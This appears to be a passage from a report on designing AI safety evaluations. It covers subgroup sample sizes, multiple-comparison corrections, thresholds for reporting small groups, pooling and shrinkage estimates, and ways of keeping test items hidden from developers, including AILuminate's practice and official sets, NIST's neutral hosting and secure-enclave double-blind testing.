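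The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each is tested at the 0.25% level. Keeping the same power then requires nearly twice as many items, so the 430 per subgroup becomes about 820 and the 2,300 becomes about 4,400.

DiagSafe shows why the correction matters. Li and colleagues compared three models with similar overall rates of unsafe responses, between 18.6% and 20.9%. The largest difference they report across 34 mid-level categories was for radiological and nuclear weapons, where the rate was 11.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 26.0% for MiniMax-M3. These percentages fit about 5 unsafe responses out of 43 and 13 out of 50. If those counts are right, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 29 points. This interval ignores that the models had the same prompts, so a paired analysis might narrow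 it. But the difference was the largest of 102 (three pairs of models in 34 categories), and the largest of so many would probably look impressive even if the models were equally safe in every category. The result justifies testing the two models on more prompts about radiological and nuclear weapons, but not choosing between them yet.

Choosing a few comparisons in advance requires a smaller statistical correction than testing every possible one. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) planned three comparisons, between sexual content and each of three other categories, of how often the risk in a prompt persisted in the response. It used 98.33% intervals so that all three together would be at least 95% reliable. Persistence was higher for sexual content in every comparison. The interval for the difference from self-harm was wide, at 2.8 to 23.9 points, but excluded zero. The paper did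 not rank the categories by how often the response was riskier than the prompt, because those intervals overlapped too much.

Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of comparisons in another way. They compare each subgroup with people who differ from it in every characteristic that defines it. For example, they compare women under 25 with people who are not women and are at least 25. Ten subgroups then need 10 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. But a difference could come from sex, age or both, and the comparison leaves out women who are 25 or older.

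### How combinations shrink the groups

An evaluator may want to know how a system treats knowledgeable users asking about weapons in Hindi, which combines a user type, a hazard and a language. Each added characteristic divides the items again:

| Division of 12,000 items | Items in each group | Upper limit after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hazards | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| And 2 user types | 500 | 0.6% |
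| And 5 languages | 100 | 3% |
| And 6 groups of people named in the prompt | About 17 | 16% |

The last division creates 720 groups. DiagSafe's groups become this small after fewer divisions because it starts with only about 42 prompts per label. Half of those prompts are in Chinese and about 30% are multi-turn conversations, so each label has roughly six multi-turn conversations in Chinese.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined this problem with models that predict patients' risk of disease. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and built known inequalities into the data. They divided the patients in 15 ways, such as by race, income or insurance, and by three combinations of these, to see whether an audit would find the differences in error rates. The median group in the test data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had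 30.

Roy and colleagues state that detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. But their table gives 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, which puts 80% at about 9,500. It also lists 1.6 points as the smallest detectable difference for groups of 8,000, which is inconsistent with 73% power to detect five points. By any of these figures, most of the groups were far too small to detect a five-point difference.

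One reason subgroups need so many patients is that only those who have the disease count towards the rate of missed cases. Dividing patients by race left about nine with the disease in the smallest group, and dividing them by both race and insurance left three. The combination of race and insurance showed the largest difference, about 70 points, but by the authors' formula the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 102 points, when the largest possible difference is 100. They didn't test the combinations for significance because they hadn't set a minimum group size in advance.

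The results for age show the opposite danger, that of missing a real difference. The average difference between age groups was 11 points and wasn't significant for any disease. But the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect was 33 points, so the result is weak evidence that the models treated all ages alike. By this measure, 12 of the 15 single divisions were too small for the differences found in them. The measure is cautious, because it assumes that both groups are as small as the smaller one, and seven of those 12 divisions still reached significance for all 16 diseases. It is still useful for identifying when the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equal treatment.

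Evaluators can measure some safety rates on only part of a test set. If a language has 1,000 items but only 100 are borderline prompts, evaluators can measure needless refusals in that language on only those 100.

### Setting the numbers before writing the items

It is best to plan for small subgroups before anyone writes the items. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately instead of sampling from everyone and hoping to get enough of each group. Suppose a language accounts for 5% of use and has a violation rate of 10%, compared with 5% elsewhere. An evaluator who sampled in proportion to use would need about 5,800 items to detect the difference with 80% power, and only 290 of them would be in that language. If half the items were in that language, the evaluator would need about 860 in total.

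Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split gives each group items in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so the group whose results vary more gets more items. In this example, the groups would get 42% and 58% of the items, but the total would be only slightly lower than with an equal split, at about 840. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from earlier audits or a small pilot.

MLCommons moved towards fixed numbers of items per hazard as it developed AILuminate. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a forerunner with 43,090 items, made by inserting 725 sentence fragments into templates. Each hazard had between 1,810 and 27,250 items, so pooling them all would have given the largest hazard 63% of the weight in the score. In the later version that Ghosh and colleagues describe, every hazard has the same number of items.

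A test set balanced on one characteristic may be unbalanced on others. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* has the same number of prompts in each of its 10 categories, but 451 prompts of critical severity and only 37 of low severity. Some groups also have too few available items to meet the target. Sutariya and Petersen aimed for 35 chest X-rays with each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, but some combinations had fewer than 35 even though they started with 41,168 images. Writers can usually produce more prompts, though they may need more time and local knowledge for some languages than for others.

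AILuminate has 12,000 items per language. An evaluator limited to 12,000 in total has to divide them among languages. In this invented example, 80% of a chatbot's use is in English and 1% is in Swahili, and the evaluator considers three plans. The margins of error at the bottom are for 95% confidence and assume independent items.

| Language | Share of use | True violation rate | In proportion to use | Equal numbers | At least 1,500 each |
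|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 2% | 9,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Spanish | 10% | 3% | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Hindi | 6% | 4% | 720 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| French | 3% | 4% | 360 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Swahili | 1% | 10% | 120 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| *Margin for Swahili* | | | ±5.4 points | ±1.2 points | ±1.5 points |
| *Margin for all use* | | | ±0.27 points | ±0.46 points | ±0.30 points |

The third plan is a good compromise. It measures the Swahili rate more than three times as precisely as the first plan, and the overall rate almost as precisely. Giving a small group more items than its share of use is called oversampling.

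After oversampling, the evaluator has to weight each language's violation rate by its share of use, which gives an overall rate of about 2.4% here. Dividing the total violations by 12,000 would give about 4.6% under the second plan and 3.6% under the third, because both plans contain a far larger share of Swahili than real use does.

Even the third plan has too few items for some comparisons. Distinguishing a 3% violation rate in Spanish from 4% in Hindi would take about 5,300 items in each language. If the evaluator also divides each language among 12 hazards, Swahili has only 125 items per hazard, so even with no violations on a hazard, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. The evaluator should decide which of these results it needs, calculate how many items they require, and, before seeing any scores, set a rule for groups that will still be too small.

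## Rules for reporting, pooling or withholding subgroup results

Agencies that publish school or employment statistics often set a minimum reporting count, which is the smallest number of cases for which they will report a group's results separately. An evaluator who can't collect enough test items for every subgroup could do the same. This would avoid publishing unreliable results, but it could also hide the subgroups that a system serves worst.

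### Unreliable numbers and identifiable people

Publishers set minimum subgroup sizes because a rate from a few cases is unreliable and may reveal something about a particular person. US school law, as quoted by the Bureau of Indian Education, requires each state to explain how its minimum number of students is statistically sound and how it ensures that the number is large enough not to reveal personal information.

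Suppose three people over 80 take part in a field test, and the report says that all three told the chatbot about thoughts of suicide. Anyone who knows that one of them took part has now learned something private about that person. Seastrom (2010), in *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting*, warns that even tables of totals can disclose information about individuals. Hiding the small group's figures may not be enough, because a reader who has the overall total and the figures for every other age group can work them out by subtraction.

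A subgroup can be large enough to protect privacy but far too small to give a reliable result. Education Next points out that when campaigners argued for a minimum of 10 students in school accountability, the federal report they cited was about privacy, not reliability. Conversely, a thousand conversations may give a fairly precise rate, but if they all came from four people, publishing it could expose them.

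Unreliable results and privacy risks also need different remedies. A confidence interval can show readers that a number is unreliable, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the people whose data produced it. Most safety tests use prompts written for the test, so there are no real users to protect and unreliability is the only reason to withhold a result. Privacy matters when evaluators use field tests or real conversation logs.

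### Rules for schools and employers

The California Department of Education (2026) gives a school or student group a performance rating only if it had at least 30 students in both the current and the previous year. For districts and counties, the minimum is 15 for homeless students, foster youth and long-term English learners. The lower minimum makes the ratings for these groups less reliable but leaves fewer of the groups unrated.

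New York City uses a percentage instead. Its Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For software that selects applicants, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio.

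The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. Employers may not always follow this rule. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found significant gaps in the law's enforcement.

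The city's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants. These are three of its 14 combined groups:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. Only the group of 17 women falls below that line, and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The group has 0.7% of the data, so the auditor could leave out its ratio. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for Black men, even though their ratio of 0.81 passes. If the true selection rates for Black and white men were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time, although an auditor who makes 13 such comparisons should ask for stronger evidence.

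In the city's second example, with 168 applicants, the 2% rule does little to screen out small groups. Two groups have only four people each, but four is 2.4% of 168, so the rule excludes neither. One of them, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, has a ratio of 0.67. If one more of the four had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00.

*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the 2% exclusion as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. But the percentages are calculated from different totals. Under the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), employers should check each year for discrimination against every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force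 or of the relevant workforce. For hiring, the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* adds any group that makes up more than 2% of applicants, and says that employers must keep records even for smaller groups.

The choice matters when few members of a group apply. A group with 5% of the local labour force but 1% of the applicants would fall below New York's threshold, while the federal guidelines would still call for a check. The low number of applicants could itself indicate a problem. Similarly, a chatbot may have few Swahili users because it works badly in Swahili, so a threshold based on share of use could excuse the evaluator from testing for that problem.

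The federal guidelines also call for more data when an employer has made too few selections to judge. The employer should keep collecting records, and the EEOC (2024) allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency sent the White House, for review, a rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. The guidelines still apply to private employers until such a rule takes effect. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the report from which New York takes its categories of race and sex.

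Safety benchmarks share no minimum number of prompts for reporting a subgroup's result. Zeng and colleagues compared models on categories of about 18 prompts. AILuminate's figure of 1,000 prompts per hazard is a quota for writing items, not a rule about which results to publish.

### What a threshold can hide

A subgroup's percentage of the test set is a poor guide to how reliable its result is, because precision depends on the number of items and hardly at all on their share of the test. A 2% threshold would drop a subgroup with 1,900 items out of 100,000, even though that is enough to measure a violation rate of 5% to within one percentage point. It would keep a subgroup with 20 items out of 1,000, where the true violation rate could be 14% even if the system passed every item.

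In a test as large as AILuminate, a 2% threshold would remove any subgroup with fewer than 240 items. Tattle's 131 prompts about caste hatred would make up 1.1% of a set of 12,000 Hindi items, so an evaluator could leave out their result. But that result would still be useful, because a system that passed all 131 would have an upper limit of 2.3% on its failure rate.

A fixed minimum count is better than a percentage, though no single count suits every claim. Both kinds of minimum hide small groups, which may be the ones a system serves worst. In the earlier example of a test divided in proportion to use, Swahili had 120 of 12,000 items and a violation rate of 10%. Leaving Swahili out would change the overall rate only from about 2.4% to 2.3%, so nobody would notice the problem from the total. Forrow, Gill and Starling (2023), in *Illuminating School Performance Measures*, found that lowering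 the minimum from 20 students to 10 in Pennsylvania would let 61% of schools assess at least one more group. It would also bring 43% more multiracial students into the accountability system.

An evaluator can also get around a threshold by redrawing the groups. If the minimum is 100 items, the evaluator can split the 120 Swahili prompts equally between naive and knowledgeable users and avoid reporting either group of 60. Merging the Swahili prompts with the 360 French prompts, which have a violation rate of 4%, gives an "other languages" group with a rate of about 5.5%. That result is accurate, but it hides that Swahili speakers face nearly twice that rate.

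An evaluator who sets the minimum sample size after seeing the scores could choose 150 to avoid reporting an unfavorable Swahili result separately, and explain, correctly, that small samples are unreliable. Readers couldn't tell this from an honest decision unless the evaluator had published the threshold and the list of groups beforehand. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer again has a reason to prefer a threshold that excludes unfavorable results.

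### Why small numbers still cause trouble

Small samples can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 5% in each of 20 languages, and an evaluator tests 20 items per language. On average, the evaluator will find no violations in about seven languages and a rate of 15% or more in one or two. A newspaper could then report that the system is perfectly safe in some languages and dangerous in others, even though its true violation rate is the same in all 20.

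The EEOC's guidance gives a similar example from hiring. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The EEOC therefore advises against acting on such a difference unless there is other evidence or the pattern continues over time.

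A cautious evaluator might publish intervals next to such rates, but people who repeat the results often leave the intervals out. A ranking makes this worse, because it puts some group last even when the differences are due to chance. This is a good reason to withhold ranks and grades for small subgroups, but a weaker reason to withhold the counts, which are needed to combine the results with later evidence. New York's rule is sensible in this respect.

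The EEOC says it prefers a rule of thumb to a significance test alone because, in a small sample, the test will often miss even a large real difference. But the rule of thumb flags too many differences in small groups, so neither a low ratio nor a non-significant result should be treated as conclusive.

### One small subgroup reported in seven ways

The options are easier to compare on a single invented result. A chatbot responds to 2,000 independent prompts, of which 25 are in Swahili and concern self-harm:

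| | Self-harm | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18 violations in 300 (6%) | 59 violations in 1,475 (4%) |
| Swahili | 3 violations in 25 (12%) | 14 violations in 200 (7%) |

The overall violation rate is 4.7%. If the evaluator withholds every group with fewer than 100 items, a reader will probably assume that a rate of about 4.7% applies to Swahili speakers who ask about self-harm. If the evaluator publishes only that group's rate of 12%, the reader will think the chatbot is more than twice as dangerous for those speakers.

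Publishing the count and the interval avoids supporting either conclusion. Three violations in 25 give a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 30%, so the true rate could be close to the average or six times as high. The evaluator can label such a result inconclusive, but should define the label in advance so that it doesn't become another way to avoid bad news. For example, a result could count as inconclusive if its interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates. If the highest acceptable rate is 10%, an interval of 4% to 30% is inconclusive.

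#### Size-adaptive testing

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that changes its method with the amount of data. The test compares how often software makes favourable decisions about different groups of people, but the same arithmetic works for violation rates.

The evaluator counts the violations and acceptable responses in the subgroup (here 3 and 22) and in the rest of the test (91 and 1,884). If all four counts were at least 30, the evaluator would use a Wald test, which divides the difference between the two violation rates by its standard error and assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution. That assumption is unsafe with only three violations in the subgroup, so the evaluator uses a Bayesian method instead.

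The Bayesian method starts from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about how likely different rates are. The default prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary item to each of the four counts. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of rates that fit the adjusted counts, subtracts the rate for the rest from the subgroup's rate in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. In the example, these run from slightly below zero to about 25 percentage points. Because the range includes zero, the difference isn't significant.

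The prior strongly affects the estimate when violations are rare. Adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable response raises the subgroup's estimate from 12% to 14.8%. With the same prior, a subgroup with 10 items and no violations would get an estimate of 8.3%. Most subgroups in a safety test will need the Bayesian method, because finding 30 violations at a 2% violation rate takes about 1,500 items. Evaluators should therefore consider basing the prior on earlier results, an option Ferrara and colleagues allow.

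They also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 90% of responses across the whole test set are acceptable, a subgroup needs at least 35 items, all acceptable, before a significance test can find that it does better than the rest. With fewer items, no result could show that the subgroup does better, and an evaluator who reports "no significant difference" should say so.

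#### Pooling and borrowing strength

Pooling replaces the small group with a larger one. If the evaluator pools all the Swahili prompts, the rate is 7.6%, with an interval of 4.8% to 12%, which suggests that the chatbot does worse in Swahili than in English (4.3%). Pooling the self-harm prompts in both languages gives 6.5%, with an interval of 4.3% to 9.7%, which is consistent with the overall average. Both choices are reasonable but lead to different conclusions, so the evaluator should decide in advance which to use. Both also assume that the pooled groups are similar, which a reader concerned about Swahili speakers in crisis might doubt.

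An employer can pool several years of hiring decisions if the hiring process stays the same, but a developer may change a chatbot every few months. An average across three versions of the chatbot might not describe any of them.

Borrowing strength, also called shrinkage, keeps the small group separate but moves its estimate towards a wider average. Suppose a statistical model gives the overall rate as much weight as 50 items. The estimate for the subgroup is then

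(3 + 50 × 4.7%) / (25 + 50) = 7.1%

and a 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 14%. In practice, the model chooses the weight from how much the groups differ from one another. Pennsylvania's education department commissioned a study of this method for schools, and Forrow and colleagues report that it could halve the minimum from 20 students to 10 while making the results more reliable. The added assumption is that a small group probably resembles the others. This improves most estimates but is unkind to the exceptions. If the chatbot really failed on 20% of these prompts, and the evaluator saw five violations in 25, the same formula would give only 9.8%.

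*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and Chouldechova, 2024) fits a regression to all the groups together, using the characteristics that define each group, instead of calculating each group's rate separately. This was considerably more accurate on two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, especially for small groups.

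A very simple model of this kind assumes that each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the violation rate. The rate for other hazards in English is 4%. It is two percentage points higher for self-harm in English and three points higher for other hazards in Swahili, so the model predicts 9% for self-harm in Swahili. It then combines this prediction with the 12% that the evaluator observed, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The prediction draws on 1,975 items and gets almost 90% of the weight, so the final estimate is about 9.4%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 14%.

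This model assumes that the combination of Swahili and self-harm has no special effect. That could easily be wrong, for example if the chatbot understands Swahili well but misses its expressions for suicide. Herlihy and colleagues recommend testing the model's fit, which can also help identify the characteristics that cause the differences. But with 25 items the test has little power. If the evaluator had seen five violations instead of three, the simple model would still estimate a rate of about 10%, with an upper limit below 15%, and a test of fit wouldn't reject the model. The interval would therefore not include a true rate of 20%.

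These are the conclusions a reader might draw from the original three violations:

| What the evaluator publishes | Result for Swahili prompts about self-harm | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | About as safe as average |
| The rate alone | 12% | More than twice as bad as average |
| The count and interval | 3 of 25, or 4% to 30% | Could be average or much worse |
| The size-adaptive test | From slightly better than the rest to 25 points worse | No proven difference, but possibly a large one |
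| All Swahili prompts pooled | 7.6% (4.8% to 12%) | Worse in Swahili, with nothing specific about self-harm |
| An estimate shrunk towards the average | 7.1% (2.5% to 14%) | Perhaps somewhat worse than average |
| Structured regression | 9.4% (5% to 14%) | Probably worse than average |

The count and interval are the best results to publish by default because they require the fewest assumptions. A pooled or modelled estimate is also useful if the evaluator names the assumption and prints the original count beside it. No real person's privacy is at stake, so the evaluator has no good reason to withhold the result entirely. Unlike schools and employers with small groups, the evaluator could also enlarge the subgroup, for example by commissioning a few hundred more Swahili prompts about self-harm.

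### When equal rates are misleading

Even with plenty of items, similar violation rates don't show that a system treats two groups alike. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model for predicting an outcome such as illness will usually have different error rates for different groups if the groups differ in how common the illness is or how easy it is to recognise. Equal error rates are therefore an unreliable sign of fairness.

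A safety test can have the same problem if its subgroups contain different mixtures of prompts:

| | Violation rate on ordinary prompts | Violation rate on adversarial prompts | Share of adversarial prompts | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Swahili | 3% | 23% | 5% | 4% |

The chatbot does worse in Swahili on both kinds of prompt, but the overall rates are equal because the Swahili set has fewer adversarial prompts. Weighting the Swahili results to match the English mix of prompts gives a rate of 7%. Pfohl and colleagues recommend such weighted comparisons, along with an explicit account of why the groups' data differ.

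That account matters because weighting corrects only for differences that the evaluator has recorded. If translating the prompts into Swahili weakened the attacks, the weighted rate will still make the chatbot look safer than it is. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that when data collection favours certain cases, both the plain and the adjusted comparisons may be invalid without assumptions about how those cases came to be favoured. For a new test set, it is simpler to commission the same mixture of prompts in every language and have native speakers check that the attacks are equally strong.

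## Keeping the test hidden from the developer

Even when test items are well chosen, the score means little if the developer has trained its model on them, so evaluators try to keep at least some items hidden. This is fairly easy when the model is open-weight, because the evaluator can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the test on its own computers. But the leading models are closed, and outsiders normally use them by sending prompts to the developer's servers, so the developer receives every item as readable text.

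The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights. But weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who stole them could use any dangerous abilities the model has. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a test. In practice, the evaluator usually has to risk revealing the test to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that existing ways of testing closed systems protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

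### What to hide and what to publish

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. Content includes the prompts, the answer key and the formula that turns results into a score. Design is what the test is meant to measure, along with the evidence that it does so.

The argument for keeping test items secret is about the developer's incentives. Suppose a system fails on 50 of 1,000 published items. Its developer could spend a week training it to give approved responses to those 50, which would cut the measured violation rate from 5% to zero but leave the rate on new prompts at about 5%. Or the developer could spend six months on training that halves the failures on all prompts of this kind, which would cut the measured rate to 2.5%. The quick fix gets the better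 score if the items are public, but it would barely change the score on hidden items, so the developer would have to do the longer work to improve it.

Truong and colleagues support this with economic models in which an evaluator sets a test and a developer then decides how to respond. In one, by Braverman and Garg, the best balance between making the test accurate and limiting the effort wasted on gaming it requires some randomness in the score. A hidden test set that changes between runs adds this randomness, because the developer can't predict exactly which items will appear.

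In other models, secrecy can backfire. In one, hiding the rules can make a test less accurate if the evaluator doesn't know what the people being tested believe about the test. In another, people who can pool what they know work out hidden rules better than outsiders can. AILuminate's working group includes people from several large developers, who may understand the test better than a newcomer does, even without seeing the prompts. The case for secrecy also assumes that developers would use the items to game the score, but a developer could instead use a published test to find a dangerous gap in its system and fix it properly, which would make the system safer.

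The argument against secrecy is about trust. If the design is hidden too, nobody outside can tell whether a test labelled "safety" measures anything more than a tendency to refuse, or whether its owner has shaped it to suit a client. Truong and colleagues compare several tests on both counts:

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Confidential questions | Published specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
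| NIST's face-recognition tests | Images that NIST often keeps secret even after the test | Published protocols, standard error measures and reports on demographic differences |
| SEAL, Scale AI's model rankings | Undisclosed prompts and thresholds | Broad categories and some account of the methods |
| HELM, Stanford's collection of tests | Public prompts and responses | Full documentation |

The SAT is closest to what they recommend, although exams for people are easier to protect because a student may remember a few questions, while a developer's servers can record the whole test. SEAL is the hardest to trust because Scale also sells training data. Even if no test items leak, that data could contain the same types of task as the test and give Scale's clients an advantage.

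It is also hard to check a safety test the way researchers check the SAT, by comparing scores with later college grades. An equivalent study would test whether systems with better scores produce fewer harmful responses in use, but developers hold most of the records it would need.

Whether to publish the scoring method is less clear. Truong and colleagues want the public to know the scoring criteria, but they also count the scoring formula as content and warn that developers can optimise for a known one. They cite a model in which hiding the weights makes a cautious developer spread its effort across every measure. A safety evaluator can get much of the same effect by publishing a violation rate for each hazard, because a developer can't use a good average to hide a weakness in one of them. Readers also need to know the weights to replace them with their own.

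An evaluator who agrees that prompts should be private still has to decide how many to withhold. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, writing for the AAIMES Network, calls this an open question but argues for withholding a large proportion. Withholding only a few offers little protection, because a developer can use the released prompts to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. The institute also recommends withholding details of successful attacks and prompts that contain dangerous knowledge, and publishing an account of how the evaluator made and checked this material, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public.

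### From public items to sequestered data

The arrangements below run from the weakest protection to the strongest. The second column concerns the items used for the published score.

| Arrangement | Who could read the items | Who has the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public items | Everyone | The developer |
| Separate practice and official sets | The evaluator, the item writers and, once the test has run, the developer | The developer |
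| Official set plus a no-logging contract | The same people, though the developer promises not to keep the items | The developer |
| Third party with sequestered data | The third party and whoever supplied the data | The developer and the third party |
| Secure enclave that works as designed | The evaluator and the item writers | The developer |

Publishing the test items lets anyone check and repeat the test, but the evaluator then has to rely on every developer to keep the items out of its training data. This is difficult even for an honest developer, because copies spread across the websites that developers collect text from.

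#### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve sets

AILuminate hides half of its main collection of prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Can the developer publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, free for anyone to use | Open-source software | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under an MLCommons licence | Open-source software | No |
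| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

MLCommons describes the demo prompts as a 10% random sample of the official test. If so, a tenth of the official items are public, which conflicts with their confidential status. The demo prompts may instead come from the practice set, and a buyer who relies on the grades has good reason to ask which set they come from.

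MLCommons designed the practice and official sets to be statistically equivalent, which makes practice scores a good guide to official ones. But many official prompts may closely resemble practice prompts, because both sets came from the same pool and suppliers could write variants of a seed prompt. If MLCommons drew prompts individually and a seed had ten variants, an official prompt from that seed would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one other variant in the practice set. With three variants per seed, the chance would still be 75%. An evaluator can avoid this overlap by putting all the variants of a seed in the same set.

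Hiding the grader also matters, because a developer that could run it without limit could train its model to produce whatever the grader accepts, including harmful responses that the grader misses.

Although AILuminate's grader is secret, developers can learn quite a lot about it. MLCommons built it by combining and tuning open safety models, and a developer can look for weaknesses in models of that type. The online practice test also uses the private grader, so any developer that receives verdicts on individual responses could use them to train a model to imitate the grader. MLCommons could limit this by restricting the number of practice runs and returning only totals for each hazard.

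The official prompts don't stay entirely hidden either. To be officially tested, a system must be available through a hosting service or its developer's own servers, so for a closed model, all 12,000 prompts pass through the developer's computers. This is one reason to keep a reserve set of prompts that no model has ever processed. MLCommons (2026) says it can rotate such prompts into use when the current ones are no longer effective.

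#### Contracts and no-logging terms

After a test has run on a developer's servers, the evaluator usually relies on the developer's promise to protect the items. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long relied on contracts and zero-logging, meaning that the servers don't store the prompts. The evaluator can't easily check whether the developer kept its promise. Even a developer acting in good faith could leak the items, for example if a monitoring system saved a copy that somebody later added to a training set.

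Safety tests can include thousands of requests for help with crimes, which would normally trigger a developer's systems for detecting abuse. MLCommons therefore makes agreements with developers that allow it to submit its prompts. Such an agreement may let the developer tell which requests belong to the test, even if it never reads them. A dishonest developer could then send those requests to a more cautious version of the model. To check for this, an evaluator could submit a small sample of items through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results, if it is willing to retire those items afterwards.

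#### A neutral host

Another option is to give the items and the model to an organisation that both sides trust. NIST does this in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), whose road map it published on 24 July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and score uncertainty.

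AITE is still very small. It launched with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST plans to accept only a few more tests and models at first, but eventually wants hundreds of tasks. It warns against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new ones.

This arrangement moves the risk to the host. NIST protects both the test data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified, but someone who broke into its systems might get both. The data can stay at NIST if NIST runs a copy of the model on its own machines, but if NIST sends the data to a company's servers, the company can read it. Developers of face-recognition software have let NIST run copies of their software for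 years, but the owner of a leading language model has much more to lose by giving a copy to anyone.

### How a secure enclave keeps both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. If it works as intended, an evaluator can send in prompts and a developer can send in model weights without either seeing what the other sent. Trask and colleagues explain how this works, starting with the chip.

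When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the hardware, so data centre staff would see only scrambled data. This protects the test items from the computer's owner, but not from the program running inside the enclave, which has to read them. Both sides therefore need to know what that program is.

The enclave calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short string of characters that would change if even one character of the software changed. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. This signed report is called an attestation. Before sending anything, each side gives the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, which prevents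 someone from reusing an old report.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. The evaluator can work this out if the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program. Anyone can then build the program from source, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.

Developers still don't want to show evaluators all the code that runs their models. Trask and colleagues answer that secret code consists of many small operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that aren't secret. A developer can black out part of its code, and software checks that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then accept code that it can't read. An evaluator can hide a grading method the same way.

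Two earlier projects tested parts of this idea. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for running safety benchmarks in an enclave when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the data, run the model and return the results.

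### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such tests with a real closed model and real hidden prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had released a year earlier. The partners called the tests double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

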